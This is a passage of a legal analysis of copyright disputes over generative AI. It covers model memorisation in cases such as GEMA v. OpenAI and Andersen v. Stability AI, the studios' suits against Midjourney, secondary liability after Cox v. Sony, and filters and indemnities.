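A week after the London judgment, on 11 November 2025, the Munich Regional Court reached the opposite result in *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a case about song lyrics. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, sued over the lyrics of nine well-known songs. It had asked ChatGPT for the lyrics with simple prompts, and the answers largely reproduced them.

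The court compared the answers with the originals and concluded that the model had memorised the lyrics. The published headnotes, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), explain that reproduction under German law requires a work to be fixed in a physical form from which people can perceive it, directly or indirectly. The court held that the weights met this requirement, even though nobody could point to a separate record containing the lyrics. A summary of the case, *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, explains that storing the words as probability values made no difference, because users could retrieve them.

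*Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction of song lyrics* (Meese, 2025) describes two acts of reproduction, one in the model and one in the answer to the user. The court ordered OpenAI to stop storing the lyrics on infrastructure in Germany and held it liable for damages in an amount to be decided later. OpenAI's appeal is pending before the Higher Regional Court in Munich.

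The same court applied this reasoning to music on 31 July 2026 (Rath, 2026, *Klage der Gema*). It found that Suno's music generator had memorised six compositions. According to The Freelance, the court compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which is still a copy even though it discards some of the original. The court also held that Suno infringed copyright by offering the model to the public.

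Comparing a model to a JPEG is useful because it shows that a copy can be mathematical and imperfect. But a JPEG holds one picture that any suitable program can open, whereas users can retrieve only a few of a model's training images, and only with the right prompts. The comparison therefore fits the images that users can retrieve, but it is little help in deciding whether the model contains copies of the others.

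The two courts describe models very differently, and The Freelance says the Suno ruling directly contradicted the London judgment. But the courts also had different evidence. GEMA showed that simple prompts reproduced its members' songs, while Getty accepted that its photographs were not in the weights. A judge could follow both rulings by treating a model as a copy of only the works it has memorised. Famous lyrics are much easier to memorise than most pictures, because they are short and appear in the same words on hundreds of websites. The illustrator could use the Munich reasoning only if she could get the model to reproduce her heron.

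### *Andersen v. Stability AI*

American copyright law defines copies as material objects from which a work "can be perceived, reproduced, or otherwise communicated", directly or with the help of a machine. That definition easily covers a JPEG. *The Files Are in the Computer* (2024), by A. Feder Cooper and James Grimmelmann, argues that it also covers a model that has memorised a work. The Copyright Office's report on training found a strong argument that copying a model's weights reproduces any works the model has memorised.

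The main test of the theory for images is a class action in San Francisco. Three artists, Sarah Andersen, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz, filed it in January 2023 against Stability AI, Midjourney and DeviantArt, a website for artists that had launched its own image generator based on Stable Diffusion. Their lawyers called Stable Diffusion a "21st-century collage tool" and alleged that it contained compressed copies of its training images and that every picture it produced was a derivative work of those images.

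#### The 2023 ruling

On 30 October 2023, Judge William Orrick dismissed most of the case but let the artists amend much of it. He rejected the copyright claims of McKernan and Ortiz because they had not registered their works. He let Andersen, who had registered some of hers, continue with her claim that Stability had copied them for training.

Orrick found the theory about compressed copies unclear. The defendants argued that a model could not hold billions of images, and the complaint described the program as learning to rebuild pictures from noise. He asked the artists to explain whether they meant that the model contained actual copies or instructions for making pictures with some of the same elements. The answer mattered most for DeviantArt, which had not trained Stable Diffusion and could be liable for using the model only if the model itself infringed.

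He was also sceptical of the artists' claim that every output was an adaptation of their work, because they had admitted that a picture made from a text prompt was unlikely to be a close match for any training image.

#### The 2024 ruling

The artists filed a new complaint in November 2023. Seven more artists joined them, including Grzegorz Rutkowski, a fantasy painter whose name had become a very popular prompt. They added Runway, which had helped develop Stable Diffusion, as a defendant. They also had better evidence, including research on extraction and a statement by Stability's founder, Emad Mostaque, that the company had compressed 100,000 gigabytes of images into a two-gigabyte file that could recreate any of them.

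On 12 August 2024, Orrick allowed the main copyright claims against all four companies to go ahead. The artists argued that Stable Diffusion is itself an infringing copy and that distributing it amounts to distributing their works. Orrick found both theories plausible. He held that the claims could proceed at this stage even if the model contained the works only as "algorithmic or mathematical representations". He also let the artists pursue a claim that Stability, by distributing the model, had induced other people to infringe.

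He dismissed their claims of unjust enrichment and removal of copyright information. Some trademark claims against Midjourney survived, including one over a list of about 4,700 artists' names that its chief executive had promoted as styles the system could imitate.

The ruling gives the copy theory only limited support, because a judge deciding whether to dismiss a case assumes that the facts in the complaint are true. Orrick said that later evidence would show whether the model reproduced pictures by design or because of a fault. Mostaque's statement was enough to make the claim plausible, but the arithmetic shows that it can't be literally true of every image.

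Judge Chhabria, of the same court, had been much more dismissive in *Kadrey v. Meta* in November 2023, when he called it "nonsensical" to describe a language model as an adaptation of the books used to train it. The writers who sued Meta had not alleged that the model could reproduce their books, whereas the artists in *Andersen* relied on research showing that Stable Diffusion could reproduce some pictures.

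#### What the artists have to prove

The court has moved the summary judgment hearing to February 2027. Orrick will then consider whether the evidence is strong enough for a trial, and fair use will be a separate issue.

On the copy theory, the artists need evidence that Stable Diffusion memorised their own registered works, not just somebody's photographs. Andersen may have the best chance, because people have reposted her comics so often that the training data probably contained many duplicates. Rutkowski's popularity as a prompt is weaker evidence, since a model can imitate his style by learning patterns from many paintings without memorising any of them. Having to test each work separately could also make it difficult to pursue the claim as a class action for thousands of artists.

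Other owners have begun to bring similar cases. Evox Productions, which photographs cars, has sued Stability, Runway and DeviantArt over at least 100,000 pictures, according to Law360's *Stability And Runway Trained AI On 100K Car Pics, Suit Says*. Car photographs are quite good candidates for memorisation because dealers and review sites may use the same picture many times.

### What follows if the weights contain a copy

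To train a model, a developer copies a picture a limited number of times, on its own computers. But if the model's weights contain a copy of the picture, the copying continues for as long as anyone shares the model. The developer then reproduces the picture whenever it duplicates the weights, and distributes the picture whenever it offers the weights for download. A website that hosts the weights may also reproduce and distribute the picture, and a user who saves them to a laptop may reproduce it without knowing it is there.

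In the London judgment, Smith also made findings about distribution in case her reading of the law was wrong. She accepted that people in Britain had downloaded Stable Diffusion many times, perhaps millions of times, and that each download would count as an import. Customers who used Stability's DreamStudio website imported nothing, because the model stayed on servers abroad. A finding that models contain copies would therefore hurt companies that release their weights more than companies like Midjourney, which keep them private, though a private model could still be an unlawful copy where it is stored.

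American statutory damages are set per work, so a million downloads of a model containing one memorised picture would not produce a million awards against the developer. The greater threat is a court order, because American courts can ban further distribution and order the destruction of infringing copies. A developer cannot simply delete one picture from the weights, and might have to remove duplicates of the picture from the training data and train the model again. Blocking the prompts that reveal the picture, as Stability did in London, prevents some infringing outputs but does not change the weights. People who had already downloaded the model would still have it.

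These consequences explain why developers resist the copy theory so strongly. They don't make the theory wrong, but they do make it important to limit it to works that a model has memorised. On the evidence from 2023, the owners of about a hundred identified pictures would then have a claim over the weights of Stable Diffusion, and perhaps so would many others whose pictures nobody has yet tried to recover. An artist can test an open model herself by running her own captions with thousands of seeds. With a private model, she can try only the prompts that the company allows, and she may need a court order to examine the weights.

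## When an output infringes, and who is liable

An AI-generated image can infringe copyright even if the developer trained the model lawfully and its weights contain no copies. Suppose an image looks very much like an illustrator's painting. She has to show that the image takes protected expression from her work, and decide whether to sue the user who typed the prompt, the company that runs the model, or both.

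### Access, copying and similarity

Once the illustrator has used the training data to prove access, a court can infer copying from similarities that are unlikely to be coincidental. If the developer trained on the scan from her website, the resemblance need not be a coincidence even if the user didn't know of her painting. If the developer keeps its training data secret, a very close resemblance is itself evidence that the data included the painting.

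Strong evidence of access does not reduce the similarity an artist has to prove. The Ninth Circuit used to accept less similarity where access was clear, but abandoned that rule in *Skidmore v. Led Zeppelin* (2020). The change is important for image generators because a developer that has copied much of the web has had access to the work of almost every artist who posts there.

The Ninth Circuit uses two tests for substantial similarity, as Fenwick's *Ink-Signed & Sealed* explains, and the claimant must succeed on both. The extrinsic test compares the works objectively, leaving out whatever copyright doesn't protect. For the heron, this excludes the idea of a bird in a raincoat, the way a heron's legs bend and the general look of watercolour. The intrinsic test, which a jury normally applies, is based on an ordinary viewer's impression of the two works.

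### Why style is free and characters are not

In 1972 a federal judge in Illinois explained that Picasso could own the copyright in a cubist portrait of three women, but any other artist could paint three women in a cubist manner. If copyright covered style, the first person to work in a style could exclude everyone else from it for life plus 70 years. Artists object that a human needs years of practice to imitate a style, while an image generator needs seconds. This objection fairly describes the harm but doesn't identify any expression that the imitator took. In 2024 the Copyright Office advised Congress not to protect artistic style for the time being.

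Style can still contribute to an infringement claim. *Steinberg v. Columbia Pictures* (1987) concerned a film poster that imitated Saul Steinberg's *New Yorker* cover of the view west from Manhattan. The court called style one ingredient of expression and found infringement, but the poster had also copied particular buildings, the high viewpoint and the shrinking of the distant world to a narrow band. A poster of another city drawn in the same spiky line would probably have been lawful.

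Characters get broader protection. If a character is distinctive and stays recognisable wherever it appears, as the Batmobile does, copyright covers its recurring traits, so the owner doesn't have to identify a specific film frame that a new picture copies. A Minion, for example, is yellow and capsule-shaped, with goggles and one or two brown eyes, and is recognisable in any setting.

The illustrator's heron probably isn't a character in this sense, because it appears in one painting. If she drew it in a series of children's books, always with the same raincoat, crooked beak and worried temperament, she might be able to stop pictures of it in poses she had never drawn.

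This protection eventually expires. The Mickey Mouse of the 1928 cartoons is in the public domain in the United States, but a picture can still infringe if it copies original features that Disney added in later films.

### Four outputs

Stable Diffusion's near-duplicate of the Ann Graham Lotz portrait repeats the photograph's framing, light and expression too closely for coincidence. Copying is therefore easy to prove, and so is similarity if the photograph was original. An output that kept only a common pose would be much harder to challenge.

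**A named character.** Disney and Universal's *Complaint for Direct Copyright Infringement and Secondary Copyright Infringement* (2025), filed against Midjourney, includes an image generated from the prompt "Yoda with lightsaber, IMAX". The image has Yoda's face, ears and proportions, so it infringes even if it matches no scene in *Star Wars*, unless a defence applies, such as fair use for a parody.

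An image generator can produce a copyrighted character even when the prompt doesn't name it. The prompt "Superhero fight scene" produced Spider-Man, and "Pixar" by itself produced Sulley from *Monsters, Inc.* The AI researcher Gary Marcus and the film artist Reid Southen had reported similar results in January 2024, when the one-word prompt "screencap" gave them Spider-Man, Loki and Elsa from *Frozen*. Some of their other prompts described a character without naming it, and anyone who asks for a yellow 3D cartoon character with goggles and overalls is probably thinking of a Minion. The wording of the prompt matters a lot for deciding who is responsible, but it doesn't affect whether the images are similar, because a court compares the two pictures and not the prompt.

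**A new scene in a living artist's style.** A user asks for a dragon above a ruined harbour in the style of Grzegorz Rutkowski, one of the artists suing Stability AI. If Rutkowski never painted that composition, the output doesn't infringe merely because it has his brushwork, golden light and heroic scale. His name in the prompt suggests that the user wanted to imitate his style, which is lawful. To prove infringement, he would need to identify a figure, an arrangement or some other specific expression that came from one of his paintings.

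### The tattoo case that could change the test

The Ninth Circuit is reconsidering its similarity test in a case that does not involve AI. Cowan, Liebowitz & Latman's *The Ninth Circuit Affirms Non-Infringement Verdict* describes the case, in which the tattoo artist Kat Von D based a tattoo of Miles Davis on Jeff Sedlik's 1989 photograph of him. She admitted using the photograph, but in 2024 a jury found that her work was not substantially similar to it. Three judges upheld the verdict on 2 January 2026, and two of them wrote separately to criticise the test they had applied.

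Their complaint was partly that a defendant can often get an appeals court to review the objective comparison, whereas a claimant has practically no recourse once a jury finds no intrinsic similarity (Morgan Lewis, *Judges Criticize Ninth Circuit's Copyright Infringement Test in Concurring Opinions*, 2026). On 9 June the court vacated the January decision and agreed to rehear the case before 11 judges, with argument planned for the last week of September (Copyright Alliance, *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from June 2026*).

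The Motion Picture Association (2026), whose members include Disney and Universal, urged the court to keep the intrinsic test. Its position is understandable because jurors can recognise a character such as Yoda without expert help, and studios also rely on the test when writers sue them. Bloomberg Government's *Tattoo Copyright Case Sparks Calls to Replace 'Similarity' Test* quotes a commentator who doubts that anyone could devise a standard that everybody likes.

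A more objective test would probably help developers in disputes about style. The "total concept and feel" test encourages jurors to respond to a picture's overall look, which is where an imitation of Rutkowski most resembles his work. If judges had to remove style before the pictures were compared, there might be little left to compare. The same change could help a photographer whose portrait a generator has closely reproduced, because she could appeal if a jury ignored an obvious similarity. It would matter less for famous characters, because copies of them are likely to satisfy any reasonable test of similarity.

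### Disney and Universal v. Midjourney

#### The complaint

Disney, Universal and several of their subsidiaries sued Midjourney in federal court in Los Angeles on 11 June 2025. *Lawsuit filed by Disney & Universal against Midjourney* (Radel-Cormann, 2025) calls the suit the first by major Hollywood studios against a generative AI company. The studios described the service as a "virtual vending machine" for copies of their characters and placed about thirty outputs beside official images of Darth Vader, Shrek, Homer Simpson and others.

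The Center for Art Law points out that pictures suit this strategy because a judge can compare them side by side. The comparisons are persuasive evidence of what Midjourney can produce, but poor evidence of what its customers usually make, because the studios chose the prompts and often asked for a "screencap" or "movie still".

Anyone could search the Explore page on Midjourney's website for "Iron Man" or "Minions" and see pictures that Midjourney had generated for subscribers, along with the prompts. In their lawsuit, Disney and Universal alleged that Midjourney already blocked violence and nudity but refused to block their characters. Both studios had written to Midjourney to complain before they sued. Midjourney told Disney in December 2024 that it was reviewing the letter and, according to the complaint, never answered Universal.

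The studios claim that Midjourney infringed directly, both in training and in generating pictures. They also argue that if the court decides subscribers make the copies, Midjourney is responsible for its subscribers' infringement. They want an injunction and up to $150,000 for each work. They say Midjourney had revenue of $300 million in 2024 and nearly 21 million users.

#### Midjourney's answer

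Midjourney answered in August 2025 that training was fair use and that its system learns much as human artists do. According to Graphic Policy's *Disney and Universal vs. Midjourney takes its Next Steps*, it also argued that users were responsible for any infringement, which its terms forbade. It said that people could have legitimate reasons to make pictures of popular characters, and that dozens of its subscribers had Disney or Universal email addresses. It also argued that the studios should have sent takedown notices identifying particular pictures.

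The comparison with human learning may help Midjourney justify its training, but it does little to justify its outputs. A human who learned to draw by watching *Star Wars* and then sold drawings of Yoda would also need a licence or a defence. The argument about legitimate uses is stronger, because an animator at Disney who generates Buzz Lightyear for work doesn't infringe, and Midjourney can't tell from the prompt who has permission.

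The takedown argument fits the service badly. Congress designed the takedown procedure for material that users store on a website, so it might help with pictures on the Explore page, but a notice about one picture of Shrek would not stop the model from making another.

#### Warner Bros. and the fight over evidence

Warner Bros. Discovery and its affiliates filed a similar suit against Midjourney on 5 September 2025 (Mogin Law, *Ruh-Roh! Major Studios Charge AI Generator Midjourney With Copyright Violations*). The suit concerns characters including Superman, Bugs Bunny and Scooby-Doo. Judge John Kronstadt approved consolidating the two cases that November.

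Midjourney then asked for documents about how the studios use AI. In mid-June 2026, Magistrate Judge Joel Richlin denied most of the request. Shumaker's *AI Copyright Showdown* says Richlin allowed only limited evidence about market harm, technical safeguards and the injunction the studios want. Сизов's *Midjourney* (2026) reports that this evidence covered AI used to make pictures and videos for consumers, but not internal work such as storyboards. Richlin also refused to make the studios disclose prompts they had tried but not used in the complaint.

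Midjourney asked for a review of the ruling on 29 June. *Midjourney strikes back* (Grant, 2026) explains the company's argument that if the studios train AI on other people's works, their conduct shows that the industry considers this fair use. That would embarrass the studios, but an industry can be wrong about the law. The unused prompts might have shown how often Midjourney's output didn't infringe. This would matter more to the size of the harm than to liability, since harmless images don't excuse an infringing one.

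#### The latest stage

Judge Kronstadt had set 19 August 2026 as the deadline for private mediation, but the case continued into the autumn. On 29 September, Richlin approved an agreement on Midjourney's training data. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026) reports that Midjourney must copy all the pictures and videos used to train its video model and versions 4 to 8 of its image model to cloud storage that the studios' lawyers control. A named person must swear that nothing is missing. The studios had inferred from the outputs that Midjourney copied their films, and they will now be able to check the training data for them.

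In July, Midjourney asked the judge to reject one of the claims about its responsibility for subscribers, relying on a new Supreme Court decision. That motion was still pending in mid-October. The timetables both sides proposed in 2025 would take the case well into 2027.

The studios' lead lawyer, David Singer, says they don't want to close Midjourney's business, only to stop it copying their films and programmes. Disney's own dealings support his claim. In December 2025 it announced a three-year agreement to license characters for Sora, OpenAI's video generator, and to invest $1 billion in OpenAI (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Disney v. Midjourney*). The agreement is also evidence that a market exists for licensed AI pictures of Disney's characters.

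#### *Disney v. MiniMax*

Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. sued the Chinese company MiniMax in the same court in September 2025. They allege that its video and image generator, Hailuo, reproduced their characters on request, and that MiniMax used the characters in advertisements promising a "Hollywood studio in your pocket". ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI companies in United States* (2026) listed the case as assigned to Judge Blumenfeld in late March. The claims are much like those against Midjourney, but a judgment could be harder to enforce because MiniMax is based in Shanghai.

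### Who makes the copy?

Direct infringement doesn't require knowledge or intent, but American courts do require volitional conduct, meaning the defendant must have caused the copying, not merely owned the machine that made the copy.

Midjourney can rely on the Second Circuit's 2008 decision about Cablevision, a cable company that let customers record programmes on its servers. The court held that a customer who pressed the button made the recording, even though Cablevision owned the equipment. A subscriber who types "Yoda" seems to be in the same position, since no Midjourney employee chooses Yoda or sees the request. The user also decides how to use the picture. Bloomberg Government's *Disney's Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* quotes the objection that nobody is "guilty of infringement before you're done painting", because the user may never use the output unlawfully.

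The studios can answer that a recorder copies whatever programme the customer selects, whereas an image generator has to supply Yoda's appearance itself when a user types the name. Midjourney also chose the training data, trained the model and runs it on its own servers. In *VHT v. Zillow* (2019), the Ninth Circuit said that a website can infringe directly if it selects the material or instigates the copying. It held the property site Zillow liable for photographs that Zillow's staff had selected and tagged for a searchable gallery, but not for those Zillow's system had handled automatically. If Midjourney's staff curate the Explore page, as the studios allege, that page looks quite similar to Zillow's gallery.

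A company also can't necessarily rely on the defenses available to its customers. In 1996 the Sixth Circuit rejected fair use for a commercial copy shop that sold course packs to students, regardless of what the students could legally have copied for themselves.

The Munich court in *GEMA v. OpenAI* held that OpenAI, not the user, was responsible for lyrics that ChatGPT produced in response to simple prompts. Under that approach, who is liable can depend on how much the user supplied, which seems right.

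| How the picture comes about | The user | The company behind the model |
|---|---|---|
| The user uploads the illustrator's painting and asks for it with a blue raincoat | Supplied the original and asked for the copy | Can compare its service to a photocopier |
| The user asks a website for Yoda by name | Chose the character | Supplied the character's appearance |
| The user asks a website for a superhero fight and gets Spider-Man | Didn't choose the character, but may infringe by publishing the picture | Has the weakest defence, because its system introduced the character |
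| The user runs a downloaded model at home and asks for Yoda | Makes the copy | Takes no part in generating it, though the weights may raise a separate claim |

A court can also hold both the developer and the user liable for the same picture. The developer's argument that users make the copies fits awkwardly with the Copyright Office's finding that the system, not the prompt, determines the expression. The two positions are compatible, since Cablevision's customers copied programmes without being their authors, but a company that says its users only requested a picture of Yoda will find it hard to argue that they made it.

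### Secondary liability after *Cox v. Sony*

If the user makes the copy, the copyright owner has to show that the company is responsible for the user's infringement. American law has two main ways to show this. Contributory liability applies to people who help or encourage an infringer. Vicarious liability applies to people who could control an infringer and profit directly from the infringement, like a market owner who collects fees from sellers of pirated records.

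The Supreme Court narrowed contributory liability on 25 March 2026. Cox, an internet provider, had received over 163,000 notices about piracy on its network and disconnected only a handful of subscribers. A jury had ordered it to pay record companies $1 billion. The Court held that Cox was not liable, because contributory infringement requires intent. Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* explains that intent can be proved only by showing that the defendant actively induced infringement or provided a service with no substantial non-infringing uses. Continuing to provide a service after learning that customers use it to infringe is not enough.

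The Copyright Alliance's *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from March 2026* called the Supreme Court's *Cox* decision "clearly erroneous" and warned that it would hurt creators of every size. Within weeks of the decision, record companies dropped their suits against the internet providers Verizon and Altice. OpenAI used *Cox* successfully against a contributory infringement claim, and Midjourney adopted the same strategy in July, as ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Citing Supreme Court's decision in Cox, Midjourney asks for judgment* (2026) reports.

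Midjourney has substantial non-infringing uses, so the contributory claim depends on inducement. The company says it never encouraged users to produce copyrighted material, according to Mealey's *Discovery Ruling, Post-Cox Claim Viability Briefed In Midjourney AI Case* (2026). The studios point to the Explore page, where Midjourney displayed images of their characters with the prompts that produced them. This is stronger evidence of encouragement than anything in *Cox*, but weaker than the evidence in *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), in which file-sharing companies had openly courted former users of Napster, a service that courts had shut down for piracy. Midjourney may have displayed its users' images only to advertise its product.

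Intent may be hard to prove when infringement is a by-product of training, as a ruling in Getty's American suit against Stability AI suggests. In April 2026 a California judge let Getty's trademark claims proceed but dismissed its claim that the distorted watermarks were false copyright information, because Getty had not alleged that Stability meant to enable or conceal infringement (Copyright Alliance, *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from April 2026*). Spider-Man's appearance in a generic fight scene may be equally unintended.

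*Cox* did not decide the vicarious claim, which an appeals court had already rejected because subscribers paid Cox the same monthly fee whether or not they infringed. MLex's *Warner, Disney oppose judgment in US copyright case against Midjourney* (2026) notes the studios' point that Midjourney's motion doesn't address vicarious liability. The studios have reasonable evidence for this claim. Midjourney can block prompts and close accounts, and it charges more for generating more pictures. The studios still have to show that their characters help attract subscribers.

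A secondary claim also requires an actual infringement by a user. In March 2025 a California judge dismissed the music publishers' secondary claims against Anthropic, with permission to amend, because the publishers had alleged only that unidentified users might ask for lyrics (Loeb & Loeb, *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC*, 2025). Midjourney's public gallery makes infringement by users easier for the studios to show.

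Direct infringement has therefore become the more valuable claim. If courts accept that only users make the copies, and a developer escapes contributory liability because it lacked intent, a copyright owner who can't prove vicarious liability can sue only the millions of individual users.

### The Ultraman rulings in China

Chinese courts have put more weight on what a platform should have known and done. Two cases concerned Ultraman, a silver-and-red giant from Japanese television.

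In February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court held that a website selling access to another company's image model had infringed the rights of reproduction and adaptation by generating pictures of Ultraman when users asked for them. The court ordered the website to pay 10,000 yuan, about $1,400, and to use measures such as keyword filters. It also criticised the website for failing to offer a complaints channel, warn users about infringement or label its pictures as AI-generated. It refused to order the removal of Ultraman from the training data, because the website had not trained the model.

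The Hangzhou case involved a platform where users could train and share small add-on models. Some users had uploaded pictures of Ultraman and published add-ons that reproduced him. The Hangzhou Internet Court held the platform liable as a contributor to its users' infringement, not as a direct infringer, and awarded 30,000 yuan. It reasoned that the platform should have noticed the infringement and acted, because Ultraman was famous, the add-ons were easy to find and the platform made money from the service. An appeal court upheld the decision in December 2024.

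The Hangzhou platform would have a good chance of defeating a contributory claim in the United States after *Cox*, because "should have known" isn't intent and the platform had many lawful uses. The person who published an Ultraman add-on would be more likely to be liable, since a tool made to draw one protected character has almost no other use.

Under the Chinese approach, a platform has greater obligations the better known a character is. This protects Ultraman well, but it does little for the illustrator, because no platform could be expected to recognise the heron.

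### Filters and indemnities

A filter can check the prompt or the finished picture. Blocking the word "Minion" is easy, but it misses a user who describes goggles and overalls instead. Checking the picture for a Minion catches both kinds of request, but may also block parodies and licensed work. Some filters block more than copyright law requires. OpenAI said in 2023 that DALL·E 3 would decline requests for pictures in the style of a living artist, although such pictures would usually be lawful.

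A company that tries to filter out infringing images is harder to accuse of encouraging infringement. In *Grokster*, the Supreme Court treated the absence of filtering as evidence of intent, though it said this would not be enough by itself. But a working filter helps prove that the company can control its users, which is one of the two elements of a vicarious infringement claim. In *Concord*, Anthropic agreed to keep its guardrails against reproducing lyrics and apply them to new models while the dispute over training continued.

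Contracts show where companies think the remaining risk lies. In late 2023, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI each promised to defend certain business customers against copyright claims over AI output, and Adobe offered similar protection to companies using Firefly. These indemnities generally exclude customers who deliberately seek infringing output or turn off the filters. OpenAI's offer covered business and developer accounts, not consumer plans. Midjourney has instead warned in its terms that if a user's knowing infringement costs the company money, it will try to collect that money from the user.

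When a company offers an indemnity, it suggests that the company expects few successful claims against careful users. The offer is not an admission that outputs infringe, and a copyright owner can still sue the customer. A small business that uses a consumer account should read the exclusions before it prints anything.

### The user who didn't know

Suppose a café owner generates a picture of a heron for a menu, and it closely copies an illustrator's painting that the owner has never seen. In the United States, not knowing about the painting is no defence to direct infringement. The café owner could argue that the developer's system did the copying, but that argument covers only the generation of the image. Printing the menu and posting the picture online would still be the café owner's own acts. Copyright owners pursue people who use AI pictures, as Alcon did over the *Blade Runner 2049*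 image that Elon Musk displayed.

If the illustrator registered her painting in time, a court can normally award between $750 and $30,000 in statutory damages for it, and more if the infringement was wilful. The court can reduce the award to as little as $200 if the infringer had no reason to suspect infringement. That reduction is usually unavailable if the infringer had access to a copy with a copyright notice. It is an open question whether the model's access counts as the café owner's. Without timely registration, the illustrator can recover only her actual losses and the profits from the infringement, which for a menu may be close to nothing.

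A court can also order the café to stop using the picture, which may cost the café more than the damages if the picture is already on its sign, cups and delivery van.

Someone who asks for a superhero and gets Spider-Man can't plead ignorance for long, because almost anyone would recognise him. The heron is the harder case. A reverse image search before printing might find the original, and keeping the prompt would help show that the café owner never asked for a copy. If the illustrator writes to complain and the café keeps using the picture, any later infringement will look wilful.
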